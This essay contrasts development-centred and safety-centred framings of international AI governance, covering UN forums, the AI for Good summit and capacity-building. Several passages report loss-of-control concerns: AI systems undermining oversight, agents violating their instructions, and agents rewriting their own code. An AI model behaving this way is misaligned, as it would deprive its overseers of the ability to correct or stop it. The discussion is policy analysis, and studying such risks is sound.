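# Development-centred framings of AI governance and their tension with safety-centred agendas

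## Development and safety as purposes of AI governance

AI governance is the body of laws, standards, institutions and agreements through which governments and others try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Since 2023 a growing share of this work has taken place at international meetings, where participants disagree about its purpose. Under the development-centred framing, the main purpose is to spread the benefits of AI, and the capacity to use and shape it, to countries that have little of either. Under the safety-centred agenda, it is to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, either because someone misuses a system or because people lose control of one. Few people want only one of the two, so much of the argument is about which should come first when money, staff and negotiating time are short.

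Before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a 2026 meeting open to all member states, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, computing power, data and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology. This is only a rough measure of the disagreement, because the submissions came from whoever chose to write, and a government that put capacity-building first may still have cared a good deal about safety.

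### What a framing is

The communication scholar Robert Entman (1993) complained in *Framing* that researchers used the word loosely. He defined framing as selecting some aspects of something and making them more salient in a text, in a way that promotes a particular reading. A complete frame defines a problem, names a cause, passes a moral judgement and recommends a remedy, though a single text need not do all four. In Entman's example, American news during the Cold War presented a civil war abroad as the problem, blamed communist rebels for it, condemned them as atheistic aggressors and recommended US support for the other side.

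What a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. Entman illustrated this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the safer programme was described as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it, but 22 percent did when the same outcome was described as 400 people dying.

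Entman also warned against judging a text by counting words. A writer can include contrary facts throughout an article without weakening its main message, and a tally of positive and negative terms will miss this. Similarly, a diplomatic text on AI may use the word "safe" in many paragraphs while every remedy it proposes concerns access. Finding a frame in a text also does not prove that the frame influenced any reader.

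Here are the four parts for the two views, in simplified form.

| | Development-centred framing | Safety-centred agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Most countries lack access to AI and the means to build, adapt or govern it | Advanced AI could cause severe harm, through misuse or loss of control |
| Cause | A few firms and countries hold the computing power, data, skills and influence over rules | Capabilities are improving faster than methods for testing and controlling them |
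| Judgement | It is unfair that some countries gain so much while others fall further behind | It is reckless to release systems that nobody can reliably control |
| Remedy | Capacity-building, shared technology, finance, an equal say in making rules | Independent testing, safeguards, monitoring, limits on the most dangerous systems |

Both rows on causes can be true, and the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) contains evidence for each. The panel's 40 experts assess evidence and do not recommend policy. They reported that the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China had 15%. They also warned that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and effective risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

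Development and safety are therefore better treated as separate dimensions than as opposite ends of one scale. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) rated the AI strategies of thirteen African countries and the African Union on each. All fourteen documents scored high on development. On safety, six scored low, two (Nigeria's and Morocco's) scored high, and the other six fell in between. These ratings are two researchers' readings of official documents, which often promise more than a government can carry out, but they suggest that a government's strong interest in development is a weak indicator of how much attention it will pay to risk.

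### An AI tutor for schools

Suppose a foreign company offers a free AI tutor to every secondary school in a poor country, and its education minister has to decide whether to accept.

An adviser who thinks mainly about development would first ask whether pupils can use the tutor, since a quarter of the world's population is offline. The tutor may also work badly in the language of the classroom. The United Nations panel cites a machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The adviser would then ask whether pupils learn anything from the tutor. The panel describes a randomised trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on mathematics practice problems than students with no AI, and those with a tutor that gave hints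 and worked in steps did 127% better. But in a later assessment, the students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed. The hint-based tutor reduced this harm. The adviser would therefore want to know which kind of tutor is on offer and whether anyone will train the teachers. She would also ask what happens when the free period ends, who keeps the pupils' data, and whether local developers may adapt the software.

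An adviser who thinks mainly about safety would focus on the model behind the tutor. Could a pupil, or anyone else with a school login, get it to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon? Has anyone outside the company tested it? If the tutor can act by itself on school computers, who can monitor and stop it? Local language matters here too, because the panel found that models produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little training data than in English, so safeguards that work in English tests may fail in the schools. But if the tutor runs on a small, older model that can do little besides explain fractions, this adviser may have few objections and perhaps little to contribute.

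The two advisers would disagree over ownership. To avoid dependence on the supplier, the first may prefer an open-weight model, which the ministry can download and run itself. Pupils' data can then stay in the country, and the company cannot withdraw the tutor. The second adviser would object that the developer cannot monitor the model or intervene, and that anyone with a copy can remove its safeguards. For a maths tutor built on a modest model, the case for openness looks much stronger than the case against it, but it weakens as the model becomes capable of serious harm.

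### Terms for risks and for groups of countries

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model that qualified in 2023 no longer does. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, gave the phrase diplomatic standing. It places particular safety risks at the "frontier" of AI, among "highly capable general-purpose AI models".

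Catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on a very large scale, such as mass casualties or the collapse of essential systems. The countries at Bletchley agreed that frontier models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", as quoted in the UK government's announcement of the declaration. The word "deliberate" is important because a catastrophe could come from a system that did exactly what its user wanted.

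Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop them. Definitions vary, so two governments can sign a statement about preventing loss of control and mean different things by it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment that grew out of the Bletchley summit, reserve the term for cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and they concentrate on systems that actively undermine oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also covers cases in which people hand over control, including a slow build-up of AI's influence over the economy, culture and government. According to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies centre in Beijing,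 Chinese literature had no established definition of the term as applied to AI.

Experts also disagree about how likely loss of control is. Bengio and colleagues record that some experts consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others consider such outcomes implausible. Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant areas. By July 2026 the United Nations panel had reported a growing number of cases in which AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision, violated their instructions. The panel also said that there were no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems.

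"Global South" is a loose name for developing countries. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), which compares 135 countries, applies the term to economies the UN classifies as developing. Some scholars prefer "Global Majority". *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) defines that term partly by a history of economic marginalisation and of racial categories imposed by outsiders. China fits awkwardly under either label. It presents itself as a developing country, yet according to the UN panel, its institutions produced 35 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 13 from everywhere else.

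The Group of 77 and China, or G77, is the main negotiating bloc of developing countries at the UN. It was founded by 77 states in 1964 and now has more than 130 members. Because its members usually negotiate jointly, a G77 position is a compromise among governments with different interests in AI.

The Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) are 17 goals, with 169 targets, that UN members adopted in 2015 and hope to meet by 2030. They cover areas such as poverty, health, schooling and clean water. None of them is about AI, but AI is discussed as a possible way to meet them.

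### How UN members adopt a text, and where they meet

Many of the texts in this dispute are resolutions of the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote. According to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, these resolutions are recommendations that do not bind states. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *General Assembly (GA)* lists the exceptions, which concern the UN's own affairs: the regular budget, certain elections, and the admission or suspension of members. A resolution on AI therefore cannot oblige a government to share its chips or a company to test its models, but it can set up a new body and settle the wording that diplomats use in the next negotiation.

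Assembly members often adopt resolutions by consensus, without a vote. They first negotiate the draft, sometimes word by word, until no one insists on blocking it. A state with misgivings can let the text pass and record its reservations in a separate statement. Consensus gives a recommendation more authority but can weaken its content. PBS's *What is the UN General Assembly and what does it do?* recounts that in 2005 Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, criticised the Assembly for passing resolutions that reflected "the lowest common denominator" of opinions. When a consensus text omits a risk, the text alone doesn't show whether the drafters overlooked it or a delegation refused to accept a paragraph about it.

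The main venues are these:

- AI for Good Global Summit, Geneva, since 2017: the ITU's showcase for AI in the service of the SDGs, most recently on 7 to 10 July 2026.
- World AI Conference, Shanghai, since 2018: an annual event, most recently on 17 to 20 July 2026, where China has promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization.
- The AI summits: Bletchley Park (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026).
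- UN General Assembly, New York: its members adopted their first resolution devoted to AI in March 2024, and in 2025 created both the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.
- Global Dialogue on AI Governance: first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with a second due in New York in May 2027.

The name of a forum or publication does not reliably indicate what people discuss in it. At the Global Dialogue, where governments had ranked capacity-building first, Secretary-General António Guterres set out four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency, as listed by IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. In a foreword to Bengio and colleagues' safety report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw linked AI safety in the Global South with inclusion and called for fair access to computing power and data.

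### Human rights and national advantage

Two further positions do not fit either side of this contrast. People who start from human rights ask what AI does to particular persons, for instance through surveillance, discrimination or sexual abuse, and who must answer for it. They criticise both sides, arguing that more access to AI does not protect anyone from a government that uses it to watch its citizens, and that a safety policy that deals only with extreme dangers can overlook harms that are already common. The United Nations panel cites an estimate that people have turned images of 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the Global South into sexualised deepfakes. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* reports that governments are paying rapidly growing attention to AI safety, but that much of it goes to technical safeguards while harms to people remain under-addressed.

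The other position treats AI governance as a means to economic growth and national advantage. The United States took this line in Geneva, where a White House adviser stressed adoption, growth and the protection of liberty, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Less than two weeks earlier, Washington had hosted a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. There, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. This position and the development-centred framing both start from optimism about what AI can do, but they differ over how its benefits should be distributed. A government that wants national advantage can count a widening lead over other countries as success, whereas someone who puts development first sees that lead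 as the problem.

One government can hold several of these views at once. Nigeria's leaders tie AI to the goal of a trillion-dollar economy, and Iluobe and Selvan note that the country's strategy also contains a formal framework for assessing risks.

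## AI for Good: AI as a tool for the Sustainable Development Goals

"AI for Good" is the name of the ITU's annual summit in Geneva and of the idea behind it. On this view, AI is a tool whose worth depends on its applications, and the Sustainable Development Goals determine which applications count. A model that forecasts cholera outbreaks counts because UN members promised under the health goal to fight water-borne diseases, while a model that sells more advertising does not, even if it is more sophisticated.

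The summit's organisers have for years presented AI as a tool for the Sustainable Development Goals. ITU's *AI for Good Summit 2018 Overview* described the aim as finding "practical applications of AI with the potential to accelerate progress" towards the goals. The 2025 summit included the AI Governance Dialogue, a meeting of ministers and officials co-chaired by Majed Al Mesmar, head of the United Arab Emirates' telecommunications regulator, and Anne Bouverot, France's envoy for AI. In their *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement*, Al Mesmar and Bouverot (2025) said that the value of AI lies in its uses in health, education, agriculture and humanitarian aid.

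Taken literally, the idea that AI is a tool for the Sustainable Development Goals is quite demanding, because AI then has to be judged against other tools. If the same money would prevent more cholera when spent on water pipes than on an AI forecast, it should go to the pipes. On this view, a country also gains nothing merely from having a more powerful model than its neighbour.

### The summit from 2017 to 2026

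The ITU held the first AI for Good summit in June 2017 with twenty UN agencies and the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs prize competitions. About 500 people came. ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit Report* (2017) lists the projects that speakers described, among them arm bands for spotting malnourished children, forecasts of cholera outbreaks, satellite monitoring of crops in Kenya and software that tracks the activity of fishing vessels. Most of these were separate systems, each built for a single task.

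Some speakers doubted that researchers were working on the right problems. Moustapha Cissé of Facebook noted that Americans were debating the effect of self-driving trucks on 3.5 million drivers, nearly all of them men. By comparison, better detection of whitefly, a cassava pest, could improve the lives of around 30 million Ugandans.

The 2018 summit was about the same size as the first. ITU (2025) counted over 11,000 participants from 169 countries in 2025, and ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026) reports over 12,000 from 177 countries the following year. Both figures include people attending other UN digital technology meetings that week, so they overstate the summit's growth. Switzerland and more than 50 UN partners now help run the summit.

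Between summits, the ITU writes technical standards that companies may adopt so that their products work together or meet a common test. It had published over 150 AI standards by July 2025 and was developing more than 100 others, according to Digital Watch's *We are the AI Generation*. It also leads an AI Skills Coalition, which aimed to train 10,000 people in 2025. A year later, ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin told the summit that the coalition had 70 partners and more than 200 courses in 13 languages (*Together for AI for Good*, 2026). These figures don't show how many people finished a course or what they could do afterwards.

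The summit's displays and competitions are its most visible part. UN News (2025) described youth robotics teams with designs for disaster recovery and waste management, and start-ups with tools for education and climate resilience. In her 2026 speech, Bogdan-Martin highlighted Israel Adegoke, an engineer in Lagos. She asked the audience to imagine a woman late in pregnancy who asks a chatbot about swollen legs. In English, it would probably warn her of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication, but in Kiswahili it might tell her not to worry. Adegoke built a speech recognition system for Kiswahili that works offline on cheap devices, and his language model for health questionnaires won a competition that the ITU helped run.

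### The AI for Good Global Commission

Just before the 2026 summit, the ITU announced the AI for Good Global Commission, a new body intended to give the programme more political weight. Its chairs are President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce. IT Edge News' *President Kagame, Salesforce CEO Benioff and ITU Secretary-General launch AI for Good* names all 44 founding members. Of these, 27 come from companies, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Xu Ziyang of the Chinese equipment maker ZTE. Eight represent national governments: the presidents of Rwanda, Estonia and Iceland, and ministers from Kazakhstan, Namibia, Nigeria, Singapore and Togo. Six work for international organisations. No one is listed with a university affiliation.

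The launch announcement called bridging digital divides "a key focus" and cited the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. The AI for Good Global Commission's *About the Commission* sets out a wider agenda under the headings of trust, access and impact, and the offline population falls under access.

This priority follows from the instrumental view, since someone without a connection gains nothing from a better health chatbot. But connecting people depends more on cables, masts, electricity and prices than on AI. The heads of the telephone companies MTN, Orange and Vodafone sit on the Commission. Their companies could connect many of the people who are offline, and would also profit from it.

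Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026) judged that the Commission might have the most success with this goal and would struggle to agree on anything concrete elsewhere, because governments disagree so much about regulation. The first meeting, on 8 July, produced a call for urgent action on trust, equitable access and practical solutions. ITU's account of the week mentions no funding or deadline for that call, though it reports that a separate connectivity coalition had passed its $100 billion target. The commissioners will meet once a year.

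### Evidence that AI serves the goals

The best-known attempt to measure AI against the goals predates modern chatbots. In *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals*, Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues (2019) examined whether published research showed that AI could help or hinder each of the 169 targets. They used consensus-based expert elicitation, acting as the experts themselves and discussing the evidence until they agreed. Members of the team explained in *Using the Sustainable Development Goals to understand and guide AI* that they had recruited co-authors to cover the subject, from technical applications to social science.

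The first version counted 128 targets that AI could help and 58 that it could hinder. The 2020 journal version raised these counts to 134 and 59, or 79% and 35% of the 169 targets. The two counts add up to 193, so at least 24 targets must be on both lists. The target on extreme poverty is one of them. Satellite images can show aid agencies where the poorest people live, but AI may also raise the qualifications that employers demand and so shut poor people out of work.

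A target went on the first list if the team found evidence that AI could help with it, even slightly and even if no one had yet benefited. Vinuesa and colleagues warned that many of the underlying studies relied on laboratory work, small datasets or prototypes. They expected researchers and companies to favour positive results, and thought harms might take longer to discover. They also found only a handful of examples from countries without strong AI research, which are the goals' main focus.

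The numbers are not always quoted with their caveats. The United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes AI as able to advance "around 80%" of the goals. This looks like a rounded version of the 79%, but that figure was a share of targets, not goals, and the sentence omits the 59 hindered targets. The ITU was more careful in 2023, when an event page quoted both counts, as IISD's *Event Highlights Potential of Artificial Intelligence in Enabling SDGs* records.

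*Artificial Intelligence use cases adopted by people and their impact* (Palliyil, Cai and colleagues, 2026) is a later review of 131 studies of AI tools that individuals choose for themselves, such as health apps and learning software. It recorded 342 uses, nearly 90% of them already in real-world use. The studies contained no information on impact for 221 of the 342. The reviewers scored the rest from −3 to +3 by how each paper described the effect, and the average was 1.02, or slightly positive. Uses linked to peace and justice averaged slightly below zero because of problems such as misinformation and deceptive chatbots. None of the 342 uses directly concerned poverty or clean water.

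So the score mostly measures what researchers have written about these tools, which may differ from what the tools have done. The review also left out systems that only cities or other organisations adopt, and a development agency may care more about those.

*The global diffusion of artificial intelligence exposes an efficiency–transformation gap* compares countries and finds that AI is associated with progress on education, energy and industry, with larger marginal benefits in developing countries. The links with climate action and responsible consumption were weaker, and the result for cities changed sign when the researchers used a different statistical model. Such comparisons may misstate AI's effect, because countries that take up AI quickly may also have better schools, electricity and administration, which are difficult to adjust for fully.

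A randomised trial addresses the problem directly, but only if it measures the right outcome. In the mathematics trial in Türkiye, an evaluator who looked only at practice scores would have counted the ordinary chatbot as a success for the education goal and missed the later harm. On the evidence here, AI can plausibly help with a large share of the targets, but it is much less clear how much existing projects have helped.

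### Birhane's keynote and the argument over "good"

On 8 July 2025 Abeba Birhane, who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, gave a keynote at the summit criticising the whole idea of AI for good. Digital Watch's *AI for social good* (2025) summarises her argument that algorithmic systems, such as those that allocate welfare payments, consistently harm marginalised people. She had sent the organisers an abstract more than a month before the talk and her slides a week before. By her account in Birhane (2025), *AI for Good [Appearance?]*, they told her two hours before the talk that she must cut material, turn the keynote into a conversation without slides, or withdraw.

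She removed references to Gaza, Palestine and Israel and changed "genocide" to "war crimes". She told Goudarzi (2025), in *AI for good, with caveats*, that she also removed a slide linking Meta to illegal data downloading. She refused to remove a slide headed "No AI for War Crimes", which carried the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. The organisers suggested adding hundreds of other logos so the slide would not single out those five. They then told her to withdraw, but changed their minds about ten minutes later, and she spoke with the slide included.

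The ITU told Coda Story that speakers were "welcome to share their personal viewpoints", but Coda Story noted that the agency did not deny demanding the cuts. The details come only from Birhane, though she published both versions of her slides.

Her broader complaint is that the summit never settles who AI should be good for, so the people on stage decide. She counted 82 speakers on the main stage in 2025, of whom 37 came from industry, five from academia and three from civil society. A defender can answer that the SDGs define "good" and that governments agreed to them. This answer is reasonable but limited, because the SDGs have 169 targets and a company can claim that almost any product serves one of them.

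The goals also cover more than the organisers seemed comfortable with. Birhane based her slide on the SDG for peace and justice, and argued to Goudarzi that companies use AI for social good as a "shield" while they supply technology for war. The dispute arose when she applied the summit's own standard to named companies.

Birhane also objected that the summit takes pride in attendance, sponsorship and the number of apps, when what matters is whether people's lives improve. The summit's own documents partly support her. In 2017 a speaker from Sentient Technologies described an AI project with 6,000 hospital patients that predicted sepsis 30 minutes ahead and helped prevent it in 91% of cases. The summit report repeats this but gives no outcomes for similar patients without such a warning. In 2026 Bogdan-Martin reported Adegoke's prize, but not whether any pregnant woman had received better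 advice.

It would be unfair to expect a full trial of every entry, since competitions exist partly to find work too new to have results. But newness is a weaker excuse for missing evidence when the claims are larger. ITU's *From principles to practice* (2026) describes the summit as showing how AI already improves healthcare and education, and calls it a platform for "scaling" solutions, which should come only after finding out whether they work.

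Companies improve their reputations somewhat by appearing at a UN event, but the case for inviting them is that they build the systems and can ignore voluntary standards they dislike. ECNL's *Calling for meaningful civil society participation* (2026), which presents an open letter from over 45 organisations and experts, accepts that industry is indispensable and asks for strong representation of civil society and academia on the new Commission. The Commission expects to add members, so it could meet this request.

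### Risk in the summit programmes

The summit has discussed the dangers of AI since it began. In 2017 the computer scientist Stuart Russell compared AI to King Midas's wish, because a very capable machine will carry out the purpose people give it, and people are bad at stating purposes correctly. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, warned about autonomous weapons. These problems could seem distant at the time. Yoshua Bengio, who later led the International AI Safety Report, told the same audience that human-level AI was "very, very far" away.

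By 2025 the organisers had moved closer to present dangers. ITU's *AI agents for good* (2025) announced that year's summit as a response to the opportunities and risks of autonomous agents. The ITU and other standards bodies released two documents on how to verify images, sound and video, as part of an effort to develop standards for detecting deepfakes. Digital Watch's *AI Governance Dialogue* programme|

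 lists sessions on verification and on the security of AI systems. Al Mesmar and Bouverot went further in their statement. They called technical standards, benchmarks and audit protocols foundational for safety, and asked for robust risk assessments as large models become more capable.

The 2026 summit directly followed the Global Dialogue, which had opened amid warnings of "catastrophic harm" (Kawamori, 2026, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*). Bogdan-Martin took up the theme, saying that agents might soon rewrite their own code and build other agents with little oversight, and that some people warned the next AI system could be the last that humans are able to control.

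Her main technical remedy was a standard for identifying AI agents. A hospital or bank dealing with an agent has no equivalent of a passport or telephone number to check, and the ITU wants to supply one. This would help prevent impersonation and make it easier to trace who is responsible for an agent, but it would not show whether the agent will follow its instructions. The ITU's new Focus Group on Agentic AI has a wider brief, which includes keeping agents' behaviour trustworthy throughout their life cycle, but it has only just begun work.

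Bogdan-Martin also said that "technology only has agency if and when we humans decide to give it". That is true when people decide to let an agent make payments, but it is less reassuring about loss of control, where the worry is that a system does things nobody decided to allow.

The AI for Good Global Commission's founding texts are milder than her speech. Its *Strategic Overview* mentions "unintended consequences", the concentration of computing power and how heavy reliance on AI affects human judgement, especially among the young, but it does not mention catastrophic risk.

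### One model with many applications

In 2017 it made sense to judge AI one application at a time, because a cholera forecast and a fishing tracker were different systems, and assessing the application more or less meant assessing the system. A general-purpose model can serve many applications, so assessing one of them is no longer enough to assess the model.

Suppose that nurses at a clinic use a frontier model to check symptoms, farmers ask the same model about pests through an advice service, and engineers at an electricity company use it to balance the grid. Suppose too that careful trials show all three projects are worth their cost. Judged by its applications, the model serves the goals on health, hunger and energy.

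The same model may also be able to find weaknesses in a power grid. EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service, makes the point that AI in general can help someone run a grid or probe it for an attack. None of the three trials would detect this danger, because the nurses, farmers and engineers don't want to attack anything, and an attacker would be a different user who isn't part of any development project.

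Counting targets does not solve this, because a tally does not record how severe or likely a harm is, and so does not separate minor harms from catastrophic ones. In a tally like that of Vinuesa and colleagues, the possibility of a grid attack might add one to the count of hindered targets. Their examples of possible harm also include chatbots with female voices, which may reinforce stereotypes about women as assistants.

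Someone who holds the instrumental view could treat a cyberattack as a bad application of AI and forbid it. This works fairly well when a company runs the model on its own computers and can refuse requests, but less well once anyone can download the model. The approach does not fit loss of control at all, because no user chooses that as an application.

Using a weaker model is often a better answer. Birhane argued for small, purpose-built models controlled by small communities, and Adegoke's offline Kiswahili system is roughly of this kind. If a modest model can identify a cassava pest, the farm service doesn't need one that could also be used to attack a power grid. Frontier models should therefore be compared with the least capable model that does the job. For many development projects, the extra benefit of the frontier model may be small, but where it is large, the conflict with safety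 remains.

In those cases someone has to test the model itself, including for abilities that none of its intended users want. Al Mesmar and Bouverot's call for risk assessments of large models lends some support to this, though it fits awkwardly with their view that AI's value lies in its applications. The clinic and the farm service could hardly do such testing themselves. A developer or a public institute could do it once, before release, for every user, but the clinic would still have to check whether the model gives sound advice in Kiswahili.

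## The AI divide and capacity-building

The AI divide is the gap between countries in access to AI and in the capacity to build, adapt and govern it. Capacity-building is meant to narrow this gap. For example, to check whether a model gives sound medical advice in Kiswahili and get any faults fixed, a health ministry needs clinicians who can write test questions in the language, someone to run the tests, and enough influence over the supplier. Many ministries have none of these. People who put development first usually hold that exclusion from AI is itself a harm, and that governance should address it just as it should address dangerous products.

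### Why exclusion might be a harm

The claim that lacking AI harms a country needs some defence, because such a country is not obviously worse off than it was before anyone had AI. Amina Mohammed gave part of that defence in *Deputy Secretary-General's message to the High-Level Meeting on International Cooperation*, a UN speech of September 2024. She described AI's opportunities as unevenly shared and its risks as "equally uneven", which means that a country can miss the benefits and still suffer the damage.

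A country can lose outsourced jobs to AI whether or not it ever adopts the technology. UNOSSC's *Anchoring South-South and triangular cooperation in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a concept note from the UN office for cooperation among developing countries, mentions AI's negative effect on business process outsourcing, the call-centre and back-office work that companies send abroad. A country can also lose its AI specialists, who tend to emigrate. Fraudsters can use AI against people even in a country that has no AI industry. The United Nations panel considers the Global South disproportionately vulnerable to misuse because it has less capacity to limit the damage.

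AI monitoring of fisheries has helped Kiribati recover about $2 million in fines for illegal fishing, according to IPS's *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026). Kanni Wignaraja, who directs the UN Development Programme's work in Asia and the Pacific, called such successes "wins within a system the Pacific did not design". She fears that the rules will be settled before Pacific countries have a say.

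Nobody knows how much countries without access to AI are missing. The United Nations panel cites conservative forecasts that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, and others that it will make economies 5% to 7% larger. If the low forecasts are right, a poor country loses little by waiting and may have better uses for its money. The Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu, whom Iluobe and Selvan quote, argued that Africa should not even be talking about AI while it lacks electricity. But larger benefits could still come later, even if the effects so far are weak. The panel points out that electricity took decades to clearly raise factories' output because owners first had to redesign the factories.

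Elumelu's objection is stronger against spending on AI products than against spending on defence, since a country needs some protection from AI-assisted fraud even if its government buys no AI products.

### Access, use and influence

The term "AI divide" often refers to three gaps: in access to AI products, in the capacity to adapt and use them, and in influence over how companies build AI and governments regulate it. These gaps need different remedies, and a country can close one while another grows.

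Access means having a connection, a device, an affordable service and a model that works in one's language. Guterres said in Shanghai in July 2026 that "one-third of humanity" was offline, as IPS reported, but the ITU's count is closer to a quarter. The United Nations panel reports that over a billion people use conversational AI every week and that adoption in the Global South lags far behind adoption in the North, though it gives no percentage for that gap. Current models work well in only a small fraction of the more than 7,000 living languages.

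A government can improve access quickly. At the Global Dialogue in July 2026, El Salvador's vice-president, Félix Ulloa, said his government had given pupils more than 1.2 million laptops and tablets (United Nations, *Bridging AI divides*, 2026). Under an agreement with Elon Musk, it then gave each pupil in the public system a free AI tutor from Musk's company xAI. Ulloa acknowledged that in mountainous areas with poor connections, pupils who could not get online played solitaire on their new laptops.

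The capacity to use AI well takes longer to build. In India, doctors have used AI to screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The United Nations panel credits the programme with saving thousands of patients' sight, but only in combination with an existing care network that treated the people it identified. Where no such care exists, the same software would mostly identify patients who then go untreated. Local adaptation matters too. The panel cites a health assistant, built into one country's national health app, that sorted patients with 93% accuracy, against 85% for a comparable foreign product.

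A country can also adopt more AI than its institutions can handle. Robert Opp, chief digital officer of the UN Development Programme, told the Geneva session that United Nations staff were seeing institutions fall behind as AI entered countries through procurement and vendors. A statistic on AI use would count those purchases as progress.

Influence over AI is highly concentrated. In 2025, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, China had 15%, and all other countries together had 10%. Companies produced 91% of that year's notable models. According to the United Nations panel, single suppliers have at least 80% of the market at several steps in the supply chain. Nvidia designs the chips, TSMC makes the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines TSMC needs to make them.

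The 75% figure covers only clusters that researchers know about, and it measures where the computers are, not who uses them. A developer in Nairobi, for example, can rent time on a machine in Virginia. Renting may provide good enough access, but the owner can end the arrangement, and the panel writes of the "coercive power" of withdrawing computing support.

Concentration also affects what people know about AI. A speaker at a United Nations meeting argued that the countries and companies with the most computing power have more influence over which risks researchers measure and which languages they test. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) says that most governments must therefore choose between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese ones, neither of which they fully control.

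Influence also includes formal participation. The panel cites a 2025 UN trade and development report that found 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, were not involved in major AI governance discussions. Fewer than a third of developing countries had a national AI strategy. The figure of 118 may already be out of date, because Guterres said in November 2026 that 111 countries at the July Dialogue had never before taken part in any discussion on AI, according to a UN news report carried by allAfrica (2026). But it is easier to invite countries to discussions in Geneva than to give them a say in which models a company in California trains.

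These differences matter when someone proposes a remedy. El Salvador's agreement with xAI greatly improved access but left the country's schools dependent on one foreign supplier. An open-weight model would reduce that dependence, but would give the education ministry no more influence over the next model. A seat at the UN would not help the pupils playing solitaire, but it might give the ministry a little influence over the next model.

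### What capacity-building consists of

Training is the easiest part of capacity-building to organise and count. UNESCO's director-general, Khaled El-Enany, told the Geneva session that his agency's programmes and tools had reached more than 50,000 civil servants and judicial staff in 192 countries, and that it would train over a million teachers by 2028. The first figure averages about 260 people per country. China also offers training to developing countries. Such training can range from an introduction to chatbots to the supervised research needed to become an AI engineer. The United Nations panel suggests joint doctoral programmes and regional residencies for this advanced training. It also recommends efforts to retain talent, since a poor country may otherwise pay to train people who then leave to work in a rich one.

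Computing power is the expensive part of building AI capacity. A government can build its own data centre, rent capacity abroad or share a facility with its neighbours, an option UNOSSC wants to study. The panel thinks developing AI now takes so much money, energy and data that coalitions of countries may have to pool their resources. Using and adapting existing models takes much less.

Money spent on data may go further. In November 2026 the panel published a brief on capacity-building, and Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) summarises its finding that data has the highest reuse value of any investment but currently attracts the least. This is plausible because chips age within a few years, whereas a carefully checked collection of medical questions in Kiswahili can help train one model and test the next. The panel estimates that more than 1,000 languages already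 have the social and digital foundations for inclusion in AI systems. It also says developers can adapt a language model at modest cost by combining an open model, rented computing power and well-chosen local data.

Regulators need skills of their own. About 80 countries have completed or are working through UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology, which reviews a country's laws, infrastructure and skills. El Salvador's review, published in June 2026, identified a gap between urban and rural areas. A government can use such a review to learn what it lacks, but it still has to hire the staff. In a discussion summarised in Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, similarly said that standards exist only on paper without dedicated agencies to enforce them.

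The UN is also connecting national training and research centres in a capacity-building network. Fourteen countries, including Brazil, China, Ethiopia, India and Kenya, had nominated institutions by February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*. By July, more than 20 had agreed to contribute, according to Guterres. The UN's digital office opened a laboratory in Valencia in May to study how different countries govern AI, and in July it agreed to work with the African Telecommunications Union on AI capacity, according to the United Nations' *News and Resources*. These efforts are too recent to have shown results.

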